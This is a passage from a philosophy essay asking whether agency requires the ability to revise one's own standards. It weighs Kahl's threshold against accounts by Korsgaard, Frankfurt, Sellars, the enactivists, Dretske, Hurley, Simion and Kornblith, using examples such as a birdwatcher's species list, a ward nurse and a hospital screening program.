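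People also identify with terrible things, as in the philosopher G. A. Cohen's case of a Mafioso who reflects on his code of honour, endorses it and lives by it. According to Grajner's *The Source of Epistemic Normativity* (2026), Korsgaard concedes that such a man has obligations of a sort, but replies that he could not endorse his way of life "in the full light of reflection". She argues that full reflection would show him that he needs some practical identity because he is human and humans cannot act without reasons. Valuing any identity therefore commits him to valuing humanity. Grajner doubts this last step because the Mafioso might treat his own identity as authoritative and see no need to base it on anything.

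Grajner nevertheless thinks a modified version of the argument can explain why people should follow norms of evidence. He says that believing there was no man-made climate change would go against who he is as a rational believer. Being a rational believer is part of what he calls an *epistemic identity*, which regulates what a person takes at face value and what she believes. On his view, reasons for belief get their authority from this identity. It belongs to one's identity as a human being, which gets its value from the value of humanity.

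To avoid the weak point in Korsgaard's argument, Grajner holds that the value of humanity *grounds* the value of a person's identity whether or not she believes it does. Someone who valued herself and denied the value of humanity would be making a mistake. But Grajner assumes that humanity has unconditional value, so his account does little to persuade anyone who doubts it.

He also considers a conspiracy theorist who values humanity as much as anyone but feels no conflict between her identity and her belief that the earth is flat. Grajner replies that unbiased reflection would reveal a conflict, because she trusts scientific evidence about nearly everything else. This reply is reasonable, but a flat-earther who acts on it is only applying norms she already accepts to a belief she had exempted from them, which in Kahl's terms is epistemic maintenance.

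### Caring which desire wins

Harry Frankfurt distinguishes persons from other creatures by their attitudes to their own desires. Ted Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a *second-order desire* as a desire to have some other desire. Someone who also wants that other desire to be the one that makes her act has a *second-order volition*. A *wanton* has no second-order volitions and does not care which of his desires he acts on.

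Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One craves the drug and hates his craving, so when he gives in, he acts on a desire he did not want to act on. The other, a wanton, may also have a desire not to take the drug, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. He can still reason carefully about how to get what he wants, and could presumably learn from his mistakes and find the cheapest supplier. He resembles the systems Kahl has in mind more closely than an animal acting on instinct does.

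Korsgaard borrows the term "wanton" but denies that a human being could be one. A person who acts on every passing desire is still self-conscious, so she must be treating each desire as a reason. That commits her to a principle, even if a poor one, and Korsgaard counts this commitment as a second-order volition. The disagreement affects whether any adults count as wantons rather than persons. Neither view requires a person to change a standard. The unwilling addict may judge his craving by a standard he got from his grandmother and has never questioned.

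Charles Taylor's essay "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) starts from Frankfurt and distinguishes two ways people evaluate their desires. In *weak evaluation*, a person weighs what she happens to want, and in *strong evaluation* she also judges some of her desires worthier than others. A man who saves gossip for lunch because it will get a bigger laugh there is evaluating weakly. He would be evaluating strongly if he kept quiet because he saw that his wish to tell it was spiteful.

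Taylor leaves more room than Kant or Frankfurt for revising standards, because he thinks a strong evaluator can reopen even her most basic evaluations. She has no fixed yardstick for this, so she can only look again at what she finds important and try to put it into better words. This describes the birdwatcher well after the hedge, when "a good morning" no longer seemed to mean a long list. One could object that she was only finding better words for what she had always cared about. Taylor would answer that the words partly shape what they describe, so she no longer cares about exactly what she did before. That seems true of many changes of heart, though it would be hard to show in any particular case.

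### Bees and rules

Wilfrid Sellars came to these questions through a puzzle about language. If speaking a language means obeying its rules, then a child must understand the rules before she can speak, and for that she would already need a language. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars answers that behaviour can also be *pattern-governed*, which is neither obeying a rule nor matching it by accident. His example is the dance a honeybee uses to direct other bees to food.

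A bee makes each turn of its dance because of the turn's place in the whole pattern. Colonies whose bees danced this way found food and survived, so the pattern helps to explain the turn, although the bee has no concept of the pattern and does not intend to follow it. *Rule-obeying* behaviour, by contrast, requires understanding the rule, because the person acts in order to do what it prescribes.

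In later papers Sellars adds that adults who know the rules train children to speak in the right patterns, and that the children eventually learn the rules and can train others. Children therefore pass through something very like the bee's condition on the way to becoming rule-followers. Korsgaard, by contrast, describes two kinds of mind that differ in structure. But someone can obey a rule without being able to change it. A football referee, for example, can apply the offside law perfectly without ever wondering whether a different law would improve the game.

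In *Mind and World* (1994), which owes much to both Kant and Sellars, John McDowell holds that people thinking about the world have a "standing obligation to reflect" on whether the links that govern their thinking are as rational as they seem. One such link is the step from "it looks red" to "it is red". He adds that thinkers must be willing to reshape their concepts if reflection gives them reason to.

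A person can have an obligation for years without needing to act on it, as when someone has promised to look after a friend's children and the friend stays healthy. Kahl could use this to reconcile his two descriptions of agency, since a person could always be obliged to reflect on his standards but seldom need to do so. If he is obliged to reshape his ways of judging when they prove faulty, he must presumably be able to. Of these writers, McDowell comes closest to making the ability to revise one's standards a condition of rational thought.

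### From endorsing a standard to changing it

Suppose the birdwatcher's father wakes on a wet October morning, wants to stay in bed, and asks himself whether rain is a good enough reason to miss the migration. Every New Year he also asks whether counting species is a sensible way to watch birds, and each time he decides it is. He can step back from a desire and endorse a standard, but he has never changed a standard. Kant, Korsgaard and Frankfurt give no reason to think he is less of an agent than his daughter.

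Kant does describe a more radical power in his 1786 essay on the beginnings of human history. Kenneth Walden's *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (2018) quotes Kant's account of the first human to disobey instinct, who discovered "a capacity to choose a way of life for himself" and felt anxious at having so much to choose from. Korsgaard echoes the phrase when she says that other animals do not choose their way of life. But a person might choose a way of life once and keep to it until he died.

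Walden takes a reason for choosing more than once from Elijah Millgram. Millgram imagines a creature called Piltdown Man, who is born, identifies his surroundings, loads a suitable program from a library and runs it for the rest of his life. He might fish on the coast or herd yaks in the mountains. Millgram thinks human beings are instead "serial hyperspecializers", who can drop a program when its results disappoint them and write a new one themselves. This design can fit people to very narrow niches without wasting them when the niches disappear.

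Millgram's argument explains why the power to change one's standards is worth having, but it doesn't show that Piltdown Man is not an agent. It is also unclear whether the serial hyperspecializer changes all his standards. Millgram suggests that people use pleasure and pain to decide which goals to keep. If so, pleasure and pain may work like the limits on the magnets in Ashby's homeostat, with the programs as only settings. Walden doubts that they must play this role, since he can imagine a potential sadist deliberating whether to adopt a program that gives pleasure and pain a different one.

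Walden also points out that people usually modify existing ways of life rather than invent new ones from nothing, and that they need other people to recognise the result. A comics inker, for example, is a kind of visual artist and needs somebody to write the stories. Authorship of this sort is less solitary than Kant's picture suggests, and perhaps Harriet Smith's only mistake is that she left all of it to one friend.

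Korsgaard comes closest to discussing revision in *The Activity of Reason*. She argues that when people question the grounds of their beliefs and actions, they also question the nature that made those grounds attractive. They then have to "construct or reconstruct" that nature, because instinct no longer settles how they should see the world and respond to it. She describes this as putting oneself back together out of a heap of desires and fears. But nobody could replace the principles of logic and practical reason in this way, because those principles hold together the mind that does the rebuilding.

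In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard describes a lawyer who finds a dead client's latest will, which leaves his money to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer could suppress the will, but she disapproves of doing so because it would be unjust. However, she has read David Hume and believes that she disapproves of unjust acts only because they usually do harm. Suppressing this will would do good, so she decides to judge by usefulness instead. She has changed her standard for a reason, but Korsgaard comments that nothing stops her from asking next why usefulness should count. Being able to step back from a standard can weaken a person's commitment to it, but she doesn't thereby learn what should replace it or whether she was right to give it up.

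Getting from all this to Kahl's threshold would take an argument something like this one:

1. Someone is answerable for a belief or an action only if she can take things as reasons for it.
2. To take something as a reason, she must accept some standard as her own.
3. She accepts a standard as her own only if good enough reasons against it would lead her to give it up.
4. So someone is answerable only if she can revise her standards.

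The Kantians argue for something like the first two premises. Kahl also needs the third, which has a good deal in its favor. A committee that would approve any paper has not really reviewed the papers it approves. Similarly, Cohen's brain scientist could implant a feeling of approval along with the maxim. The patient would then say that she endorsed the maxim, but nothing could have led her to say anything else. Cohen's demand for insight also partly supports the premise. Someone who understands that she should trust her eyes because they are usually accurate will also understand why she shouldn't trust them in fog.

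A story of John Locke's suggests an objection. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a friend he has been longing to see, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted, and willingly stays to talk, although he could not have left. In the same way, the birdwatcher's father might endorse his list after careful thought even if some quirk of his brain, which has never come into play, would have stopped him from giving it up. The quirk hardly seems to make his endorsement any less his own.

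The premise also fits some standards badly. Reasons could not lead anyone to give up all inference, because following them requires inference, yet people seem perfectly answerable for how they infer. The premise is most convincing for standards like the list, which could be mistaken and which a person could live without. Even there, the father would meet its condition if an hour at the hedge would have changed his mind as it changed his daughter's. Nor does the premise explain what reasons against a standard could appeal to if every standard is the agent's own. Because of this gap, Tom O'Shea argues in *A Law of One's Own* that self-legislation of Korsgaard's kind collapses into arbitrariness.

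## Can there be agency without revising standards?

Most philosophers who write about agency would count the birdwatcher's father as an agent whether or not anything could make him give up his list, and many would count the duck too. Some think keeping oneself alive is enough for agency, while others ask for control over one's own body, or for reasons learned from experience.

Elisabeth Pacherie gives a reason to start with simple creatures. Philosophers have usually taken human intentional action as their model of agency, and she points out that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms. Someone who starts from human deliberation is likely to describe a spider mainly by the human abilities it lacks.

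### Staying alive

Kahl contrasts agency with biological maintenance, but on the *enactive* account, agency begins with biological maintenance. Enactivism is a school of cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. In "Defining Agency" (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for agency. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, as a cell does by building the membrane that holds its chemistry together. It must be a source of its interactions with its surroundings, and not just be acted on. Its activity must also be able to succeed or fail by a norm that comes from the agent itself.

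A bacterium swimming towards sugar fits these conditions well. It swims in short runs with random turns between them, and it turns less often while the sugar is getting stronger, so it tends to drift towards the source. The sugar feeds the chemistry that rebuilds the cell, including the parts it swims with. If the bacterium keeps failing to find food, it dies, so nobody outside has to decide that finding sugar counts as success. A thermostat set to 69°F is different, because a cold room matters only to the owner and does the thermostat no harm.

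Di Paolo had argued in 2005 that staying alive does not by itself give an organism norms of this kind, since it only separates the living from the dead. For things to go better or worse for it, the organism also needs *adaptivity*, the ability to detect that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and to act before it reaches them. A candle flame helps to keep itself going, because its heat melts the wax it burns, but it does nothing different when the wax runs low.

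These limits are much like Ashby's essential variables, though an enactivist would deny that evolution set the kitten's limits as Ashby set the homeostat's. Evolution explains why there are kittens, but a kitten that had come together by chance five minutes ago would have the same limits, because it would consist of the same processes, which would fail at the same temperatures. If that is right, the duck's need for waterproof feathers is not an inherited standard in quite the way the birdwatcher's list is, since she got the list from somebody else and could exist without it.

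The account works less well for standards that have little to do with staying alive. A Pacific salmon stops feeding, swims up a river, spawns and dies, and it would be strange to call this a failure. The birdwatcher's father does nothing for his survival by standing in the rain in October. Some enactivists suggest that habits also keep themselves going and so have norms of their own. But smoking keeps itself going too, and few people would say that a smoker is doing well just because his habit persists.

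In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that maintenance is too weak a condition for agency. They point out that a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, and they think the word "agency" stops being useful if it applies wherever an observer can pick out a preferred state. They direct this objection at Ashby and also at Barandiaran and his colleagues. This seems unfair to Barandiaran, because a thermostat does not build itself and so fails his first condition.

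López-Díaz and Gershenson's own theory distinguishes four properties. A duck has *autonomy* because its body regenerates the parts that keep it going, and *goal-directedness* because its activity tends to keep it alive. It has *agency* because it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings based on what may happen, as when it leaves the bank at the sight of a fox that has not yet touched it. *Open-endedness* is the ability to reconstruct the variables and norms that define what future survival will require. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that this ordering records which relations an organisation has and is not an evolutionary ladder. But it does place the reconstruction of norms beyond agency, as a separate property.

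Open-endedness also differs slightly from Kahl's threshold, because it need not involve reasons. When some fish became able to breathe air, a shortage of oxygen in the water stopped being fatal to them, so the standard changed without the fish judging it to be faulty.

### The spider and the strings

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt compares a spider walking across a table with one whose legs a boy moves by pulling on strings. The legs might move in the same way in both cases, but only the first spider is moving them. Frankfurt attributes the difference to *guidance*. A creature acts when it guides its movement and stands ready to correct it if something interferes. The guidance must come from the creature as a whole. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the person guides the widening, rather than the person as a whole.

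Frankfurt also distinguishes persons from wantons by whether they have second-order volitions. The spider is presumably a wanton, so he cannot have thought that acting requires a creature to care about its own desires.

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, extends the idea to creatures even simpler than spiders. He defines *primitive agency* as behaviour of the whole organism that serves a function and comes from its central capacities for behaviour. A single-celled paramecium can therefore act when it swims, whereas a duck's digestion is not action. Burge's *natural norms* are standards for how well a creature performs its functions. A spider falls short of one when it jumps at a fly and misses. These norms apply to a creature whether or not it could understand them.

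It is hard to say what makes behaviour belong to the whole organism. When a duck shivers, most of its body moves, and the shivering helps keep it warm, but it seems to happen to the duck rather than be something the duck does. "Whole" must therefore refer to where the control comes from, and in a single-celled organism it isn't obvious what would count as central control. Two biologists could agree on every detail of how a paramecium swims and still disagree about whether it was acting.

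Even so, the spider is a problem for the idea that agency starts with revision. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* discusses a familiar worry about theories that define an action as a movement caused by the right mental states. If a desire makes the arm go up, the agent seems to have nothing left to do. Some philosophers respond by adding richer kinds of practical thought to the causes. The dissertation argues that this will not help unless the theory already explains how the whole agent can perform a movement that has mental causes. On this view, higher rational capacities presuppose a more basic power of self-movement.

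The same seems true of changes in a standard. Suppose the sight of the exhausted bird had set off a chain of events in the birdwatcher's brain that ended with her not caring about lists. Whether she revised her standard or merely underwent a change depends on whether she made the change or only some part of her did. Kahl's requirement that the change be endogenous doesn't settle this, because the widening of a pupil is endogenous too. If revising a standard is something an agent does, it can hardly be what makes something an agent in the first place.

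Kahl can fairly reply that he means the kind of agency that makes someone answerable, and that the spider can move its own legs without being answerable for anything. But he then needs the spider's kind of agency, or something like it, as part of his own account.

### Reasons of one's own

In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), Fred Dretske argues that agency requires more than guidance. An agent's inner states must control its movements because of what those states mean. In some thermostats, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heat. The bend carries information about the temperature, but it controls the heating only because an engineer knew what the bend would indicate and wired it up. Plants are in much the same position, with natural selection in place of the engineer. The scarlet gilia can change from red to white in summer, when hummingbirds leave and moths that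 prefer pale flowers take over pollination. Whatever triggers the change does so because of what it indicated in earlier generations, not because of anything this plant has learned.

Dretske's example of an agent is a bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. The next day it sees a viceroy, which looks like a monarch but in Dretske's example is good to eat, and leaves it alone. The butterfly's look now controls what the bird does because the bird got sick after eating one that looked the same. So the bird has its own reason for leaving the viceroy alone, even if it is mistaken about this butterfly.

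In Kahl's terms, this is epistemic maintenance. The bird has changed its expectations, but being sick was a bad result before the first butterfly and still is after the second. Dretske finds agency in this case, whereas Kahl says that maintenance alone is not yet agency.

Dretske's test gives some odd results. If one duck flees foxes by instinct and another has learned to, only the second flees for a reason, even if both see the same fox and leave equally fast. But the idea behind the test has some merit. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* cites Dretske for the claim that a high degree of agency requires learning, because the more of a system's behaviour is built in, the more its designer is still in control.

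An example in Watson's (2023) *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* suggests that whoever arranges a system's learning does not fully control the result. Watson describes two versions of a small neural network, a program made of simple connected units, whose task is to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is high. Both versions get all four training examples right, but in different ways, and they disagree on half the range of inputs they could receive. The examples therefore do not determine how the network will treat a new case. Watson concludes that behaviour can belong to a whole system, through the system's own history, and not just to its parts or its training.

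This is a reasonable sense of "belong", but it is weaker than Dretske's. A trait can come from a system's own history without the system having it for any reason. If the birdwatcher had simply grown bored with lists, her boredom would also have come from her own history.

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can act for its own reasons even if it cannot generalise them, and she does not make learning the test of whether it does. Such animals may have only "islands of practical rationality". She imagines a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, and that infers and makes use of the fact that A dominates C. The same monkey cannot infer that tree A has more fruit than tree C from the fact that A has more than B and B has more than C. Hurley claims only that such a monkey is possible, and that it would be acting for reasons when it used its inferences about dominance.

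Hurley sets two conditions for this. The first, *holism*, is that the animal can combine its ends and means in different ways. It can try another means when one fails, and it can use the same means for a new end. The second, *normativity*, is that the animal can make mistakes. A thermostat has a simple kind of holism, since it does different things in different conditions to reach the same target. But suppose a thermostat set to 69°F keeps the room at 65°F. Nothing in the thermostat determines whether it is failing to keep the room at 69 or succeeding in keeping it at 65. Hurley thinks that more complex and flexible control, together with an evolutionary history that gives the animal's capacities their functions, is enough for an animal to be able to make mistakes. She admits that she has no conclusive argument for this.

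Hurley does have a good reply to anyone who thinks that human concepts would settle the matter. A person might draw the monkey's inference about people but not about trees. He may be misapplying the ordinary rule, or he may be perfectly following a different rule, "stransitivity", which requires the inference only in social contexts. This is a version of a puzzle that Saul Kripke published in 1982, and it is as hard to solve when it concerns people as when it concerns monkeys.

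None of Hurley's conditions concerns revising a standard, and her monkey lacks what Korsgaard calls normative self-government. But the puzzle about mistakes matters to Kahl too. We can say that a system has revised a standard only if there is a fact about which standard it had before. Otherwise the same behaviour could be an error by the old standard or a success by the new one. If Hurley is right, that fact depends partly on the system's history and surroundings, which we can't discover by checking whether L falls within O(S).

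### Keeping one's beliefs in order

The birdwatcher who checked doubtful entries against recordings and struck out two of them was doing epistemic maintenance, and Matthew Chrisman would say she was exercising cognitive agency. He thinks philosophers looking for agency in belief have concentrated on beliefs themselves, or on the moment of forming one, and have neglected how people maintain a whole system of beliefs by checking, sustaining and adjusting them. Chrisman regards this maintenance as a central exercise of cognitive agency and thinks many norms for belief apply to it.

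Chrisman and Kahl use nearly the same word for opposite purposes, but they may not mean the same thing by it. Kahl's term also covers the screening program that re-estimates its risks every month. Chrisman is interested in what people do with reasons or for reasons, so he does not have to say that the program exercises agency. The notebook is still an awkward case for Kahl. If the birdwatcher had known that two entries were doubtful and left them in, her club could properly have asked her to justify that, even though her standard for a good record would not have been in question.

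In *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, Simion requires very little for someone to count as an agent in believing. Sceptics argue that nobody is such an agent, because people cannot believe things at will and because a belief is a state, like being tall. Simion replies that sitting in a chair is also a state, yet it is up to the sitter in a way that her height is not. She adds that people constantly criticise one another's beliefs, and that those they criticise defend themselves instead of calling the criticism out of place.

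Simion's main target is the view that someone exercises epistemic agency only when she responds to evidence. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses this view to explain what is wrong with extracting confessions. Police who keep a suspect awake until he confesses give him no evidence that he is guilty, so Lackey says they bypass his agency. Simion objects with the case of George, who ignores women when they speak. His colleague Anna, an expert, tells him one thing. His colleague Dan, who knows nothing about the subject and is notorious for lying about it, tells him the opposite, and George believes Dan. George has not responded to the evidence any more than the exhausted suspect has, but his failure is his own in a way that the suspect's confession is not.

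Simion concludes that exercising epistemic agency requires only an unobstructed capacity to respond to evidence. The police obstruct the suspect's capacity, while George fails to use his even though nothing obstructs it.

How far Simion's account is from Kahl's depends on what the evidence may be about. George's trouble is partly that he has a bad standard, since he gives women's testimony no weight. If he has the capacity to take in evidence that this policy leads him astray, he can revise a standard in something like Kahl's sense. If he could take in evidence about everything except that policy, many people would be less sure that his capacity was unobstructed. Simion's account may therefore include some power of revision, at least in cases like George's. She says that a thermometer is not an epistemic agent, which seems right, but the screening program is a harder case because it responds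 to evidence.

According to Olson's *A Case for Epistemic Agency* (2015), Hilary Kornblith regards epistemic agency as a myth because people do not control the processes that respond to reasons and produce their beliefs. In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith also argues that reflecting on their beliefs does not give people control over them. When a woman reflects on a belief, she forms further beliefs about it, and she has no more control over the processes that produce these than over those that produced the original belief. If a belief is not properly hers until she has scrutinised it, then the conclusion she reaches by scrutinising it is not hers until she has scrutinised that too, and so on. If the series can stop at an unscrutinised conclusion, it is unclear why it could not have stopped at the original belief.

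Reflection can also be a poor guide to why people believe what they do. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

Kornblith's argument is a serious challenge to the view that stepping back from a belief gives a person a special kind of control, but it does not show that reflection makes no difference. A second thermometer works by the same physics as the first, but we can still use it to find that the first reads two degrees too high. The birdwatcher's thoughts at the hedge may have been as automatic as her recognition of a chiffchaff, but they still changed how she spent her mornings. Kornblith's argument does cast doubt on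 Kahl's claim that a threshold separates two kinds of system.

Olson accepts that nobody has direct control over how evidence produces belief. He instead locates epistemic agency in the motivation and ability to change one's methods of forming beliefs. His example is Campbell, who would like to talk to other lovers of scotch but can do little more than tell scotch from rye. Campbell reads tasters' notes, learns the jargon and pays attention to what he is drinking until he can tell a whisky's age and region, without ever choosing what to believe.

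Olson comes closer to Kahl than the others do, because he requires people to work on how they judge. But Campbell's standard, accuracy about scotch, stays the same throughout. Olson also mentions reflecting on what one has accepted as sufficient evidence, which could change a standard of evidence. Even then, the person would usually still aim to believe what is true.

### Babies and ordinary mornings

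If agency requires the ability to revise one's standards, then babies are not agents, yet Kelso (2016) looks for the origin of agency in babies. Researchers tie a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the cot, so that the mobile moves when the baby kicks. The baby soon kicks much more. Kelso takes this as a sign that the baby has discovered it is moving the mobile, and he thinks the sense of being an agent emerges from that discovery. A three-month-old cannot yet ask whether moving the mobile is worth the effort. It will be able to when it is older, but Kahl's test has to concern what a system can do now.

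The requirement also seems to exclude most of what adults do. People cook dinner, add up bills and drive to work without revising any standards. In *Episodic Agency*, Kahl accepts much of this exclusion. He argues that philosophers who treat agency as a standing capacity, such as responsiveness to reasons, find it in too many places and so trivialise freedom and responsibility. He calls the ordinary state, in which inherited norms and roles fit the situation, *epistemic alignment*. People have to take ownership of the terms they act on only when those norms and roles stop fitting, which he calls an *epistemic rupture*.

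Suppose a nurse works on a ward where the rule is to wake every patient at six and take his temperature. She has done this for years. One morning, a dying man who has been in pain all night has just fallen asleep. The rule was not written with him in mind, and whatever she does next will be her own act in a way that what she did on other mornings was not. Kahl's account describes this well and explains why she might remember that morning, out of several thousand, as the one when she really had to decide something.

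Kahl's account does less well with George. He has experienced no rupture. His habit of ignoring women gives him no trouble, and if his male colleagues share it, his beliefs fit his surroundings. That fit is a large part of what is wrong, so it would be perverse to excuse him because of it. Kahl could say that Anna's expertise *ought* to have caused a rupture, but then George is responsible because of a rupture that never happened. The most likely reason it ought to have happened is that he was able to respond to what Anna said, and that ability is a standing capacity of the kind Kahl hoped to do without.

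The duck also faces ruptures of a sort. When the pond freezes, the routines that served it all autumn stop working. It walks about on the ice and eventually flies off to look for open water, without taking ownership of anything. The nurse can do something at such a moment that the duck cannot, and presumably she could have done it the day before, had the man fallen asleep then. Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill fits her ordinary mornings. The driver may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in.

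Kahl's wording allows for this. He says that agency becomes "explanatorily salient" when alignment fails, which could mean that it was there before but had nothing to explain. On that reading, *Episodic Agency* no longer conflicts with his definition of generative agents in terms of a capacity. But he would then disagree with the philosophers he criticises only about when the capacity they describe is worth mentioning. He also says that agency is not a continuous feature of action or belief, which is hard to reconcile with this reading.

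A rupture need not lead to revision. The nurse may think hard about the sleeping man, decide that the doctors do need his temperature, and wake him. She has made the rule her own by deciding to keep it. So even if Kahl is right that agency is episodic, it does not follow that the episodes consist of changing standards.

He adds that institutional roles can *foreclose* agency, so that even competent, well-meaning people cannot exercise it. For example, a ward might give its nurses no way to record a missed temperature and discipline anyone whose chart has a gap. This seems possible, but people also say their role left them no choice when they had an alternative they disliked.

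### How much of this is about a word?

Dung describes agency along five dimensions because he thinks no single criterion is adequate. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and *intentionality*, by which he means acting for reasons. One system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on all five and higher on at least one. To be an agent at all, a system needs only minimal goal-directedness, which all living things have and pocket calculators lack.

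A being can rank high on one dimension of agency and low on another. Dung says that a cat is highly autonomous because it can learn and acquires new preferences during its life. A woman with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has very little efficacy, but she may be able to reconsider every standard she has. Dung's scheme does not determine whether she or the cat is more of an agent, and it is not clear that anyone needs to settle this.

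Dung treats revision as part of intentionality, one dimension of agency. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and then revise or endorse them. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to qualify. The birdwatcher's father easily meets this condition, since he reconsiders his list every New Year, even though he always keeps it. Dung's account therefore includes something close to Kahl's threshold, but only as a high position on one dimension, and falling below it does not rule out agency.

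Dung also says that his account can be read either as a claim about what agency really is or as a proposal for a useful concept. On the second reading, different concepts can be useful for different purposes. A zoologist studying how paramecia find food has good reason to use Burge's concept, while investigators in a hospital inquiry have good reason to use a narrower one.

To test whether a dispute is only about a word, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that the two sides stop using that word and see whether they still disagree. Without the word "agency", Frankfurt could say that the spider guides its legs, and Kahl could say that it cannot revise its standards. Both would be right, and they would have nothing left to disagree about. Much the same goes for Kelso's babies, since nobody thinks that a baby is answerable for kicking.

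Other disagreements remain even if we stop using the word "agency". Kahl and the enactivists still disagree about whether the duck's standards come from outside it or from its being alive. George's colleagues can still ask whether he is to blame for believing Dan, and whether he would be to blame if no evidence could have changed his policy about women. Simion and Kahl might well answer these questions differently.

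Kornblith's doubt also remains, because he could grant that the birdwatcher changed her standard and still deny that this was different in kind from learning to tell two warblers apart. He would say that in both cases something she noticed led her to change her mind. When she was learning the songs, seeing the bird showed her that she had been wrong. To show that changing her standard was different, Kahl would have to explain what showed her that the list was wrong, and why that was not just another standard she already had.

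## By what standard could a standard be revised?

If the sight at the hedge showed the birdwatcher that her list was a bad standard, she must already have cared about something besides the list. If she had cared about nothing else, it is hard to see how the sight could have counted against the list at all. Any system that seems to revise a standard faces the same difficulty, which one can set out as an argument:

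1. Either the system judges the change by some further standard, or it does not.
2. If it does not, nothing makes this change better than any other, so the change is arbitrary.
3. If it does, the system either inherited the further standard or reached it by an earlier revision.
4. If it inherited the further standard, it is still keeping to an inherited standard, only one level up.
5. If it reached the further standard by an earlier revision, the same question arises about that revision.
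6. No system has made infinitely many revisions, so the series ends either in an inherited standard or in an arbitrary change.

If the argument works, every supposed revision is either epistemic maintenance or something close to drift. The hospital board, for example, dropped accuracy as its measure because it wanted to find sick people while doctors could still treat them. If someone asks a board member why early treatment matters, she may say that untreated illness shortens lives. If he then asks why shorter lives are bad, she will probably find the question strange. She has believed that they are since childhood and did not work it out for herself, so by the fourth premise the board was only doing epistemic maintenance. The fourth premise would not apply if the board had chosen by tossing a coin, but the board would hardly have been more of an agent for doing so.

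The ancient Greek sceptics argued in much the same way against anyone who claimed to have a test for truth, by asking how they had tested the test itself. They also considered a possibility that the argument above leaves out, which is that reasons might run in a circle, with each standard supported by others that it helps to support. The sceptics thought such a circle was no better than a bare assumption, while several modern replies amount to saying that it is better if it is large enough.

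### The redescription objection

A critic can make the same point against Kahl's formal definition, on which a system crosses the threshold when it can operate on its own evaluative function L. Suppose a system changes L by some rule U, so that next month's standard depends on this month's standard and on the evidence e that has come in:

Lₜ₊₁ = U(Lₜ, eₜ)

The critic now writes down a higher-order function, L′, which gives full marks for following U and none for anything else. The system gets full marks every month. L′ never changes, and the system cannot operate on it. So the system was optimising under a fixed standard all along, and the changes in L were only steps in that optimisation.

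This seems right about the screening program that raised the weight it gave to missed patients, since its limit of five misses a month never changed. The critic would say the same of the board, with "find treatable illness in time" as its L′.

But the recipe for L′ works on everything. A stone rolling down a hill scores perfectly on a function that rewards rolling exactly as that stone rolls. If the birdwatcher had grown bored with lists, she would have scored perfectly on a function that rewarded growing bored. Such a function isn't a standard, because nothing can fail a function written to fit whatever it does. The limit of five is a real standard, because the program could fail to meet it and did so four months in a row.

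The critic therefore has to find an L′ that the system could fail to meet. L′ must also determine which revision the system makes, or it won't explain why the system adopted one new standard rather than another. The limit of five and the instruction to raise the weight by 1 together do this. For the birdwatcher, the obvious candidate is the care she had always had for birds. She could certainly have failed by that standard, but it is less clear that it determined what she would do, since plenty of people in the crowd cared about birds and presumably went on to the next hedge.

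### Giving oneself a law

Kant's readers call this dilemma the paradox of self-legislation. In *Autonomy Without Paradox*, Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019) quote a version by Terry Pinkard, a historian of German philosophy. If I am to impose a principle on myself, I presumably need a reason to do so. But if I already had that reason, I did not impose it on myself, and on Kant's view, as Pinkard reads him, only what I impose on myself can bind me. Kleingeld and Willaschek add that if an act of my will makes a law binding, another act should be able to release me, much as someone who has promised only himself to stop smoking can release himself from the promise.

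O'Shea distinguishes why someone should legislate for herself from how she should do it. Korsgaard explains why people need a principle of their own, but O'Shea thinks she says much less about how they should choose one. Her argument rules out identities that conflict with the value of humanity, but it leaves people free to be students of German or hip-hop fans, or to stop being either. He argues that only consistency and the person's own endorsement can guide the choice among permitted identities. A surgeon who wonders whether to give up medicine for the cello breaks no moral law either way, but she would still like reasons for choosing one over the other.

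Kleingeld and Willaschek deny that Kant ever faced the paradox. On their reading, he never claims that people legislate the basic principle of morality. Self-legislation concerns only particular moral laws, such as the one against lying, and even there Kant tells people to act *as if* they were giving the law. The basic principle belongs to practical reason itself and has no author inside or outside the agent.

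This reading of Kant does not prove that such a principle exists, but it does expose the fourth premise's assumption that any standard a system did not set was handed to it by someone else, like the list the birdwatcher got from her father. A principle that nobody could reason without would be neither created by the reasoner nor imposed by someone else. It would also be very general, and would probably not determine how many false alarms a hospital should accept.

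Pinkard and Robert Pippin find a different solution in Hegel. They take him to hold that nobody can bind himself alone. People bind one another by holding each other to norms, which each person partly sets and is partly subject to. English works somewhat like this. Its speakers set its rules collectively, but a speaker who ignores them will not be understood.

Khurana (2013), in *Paradoxes of Autonomy*, similarly argues that the paradox stops being fatal if we think of autonomy as taking part in a practice instead of laying down a law, though he thinks some tension between freedom and law will always remain. Englander (2015), in *Freedom in Hegel*, is less satisfied with Pippin's reliance on self-legislation. He finds two competing ideas of freedom in it: being clear about one's reasons and identifying with one's deeds. He thinks the first fits Hegel's own conception and leaves room for concepts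 to change over time.

The appeal to shared practices explains how someone can be subject to a norm that she also helps to make, but not what makes a change in the practice an improvement. A department whose members all ignore what women tell them also has a shared practice, and the members may hold one another to it strictly.

### Desires about desires

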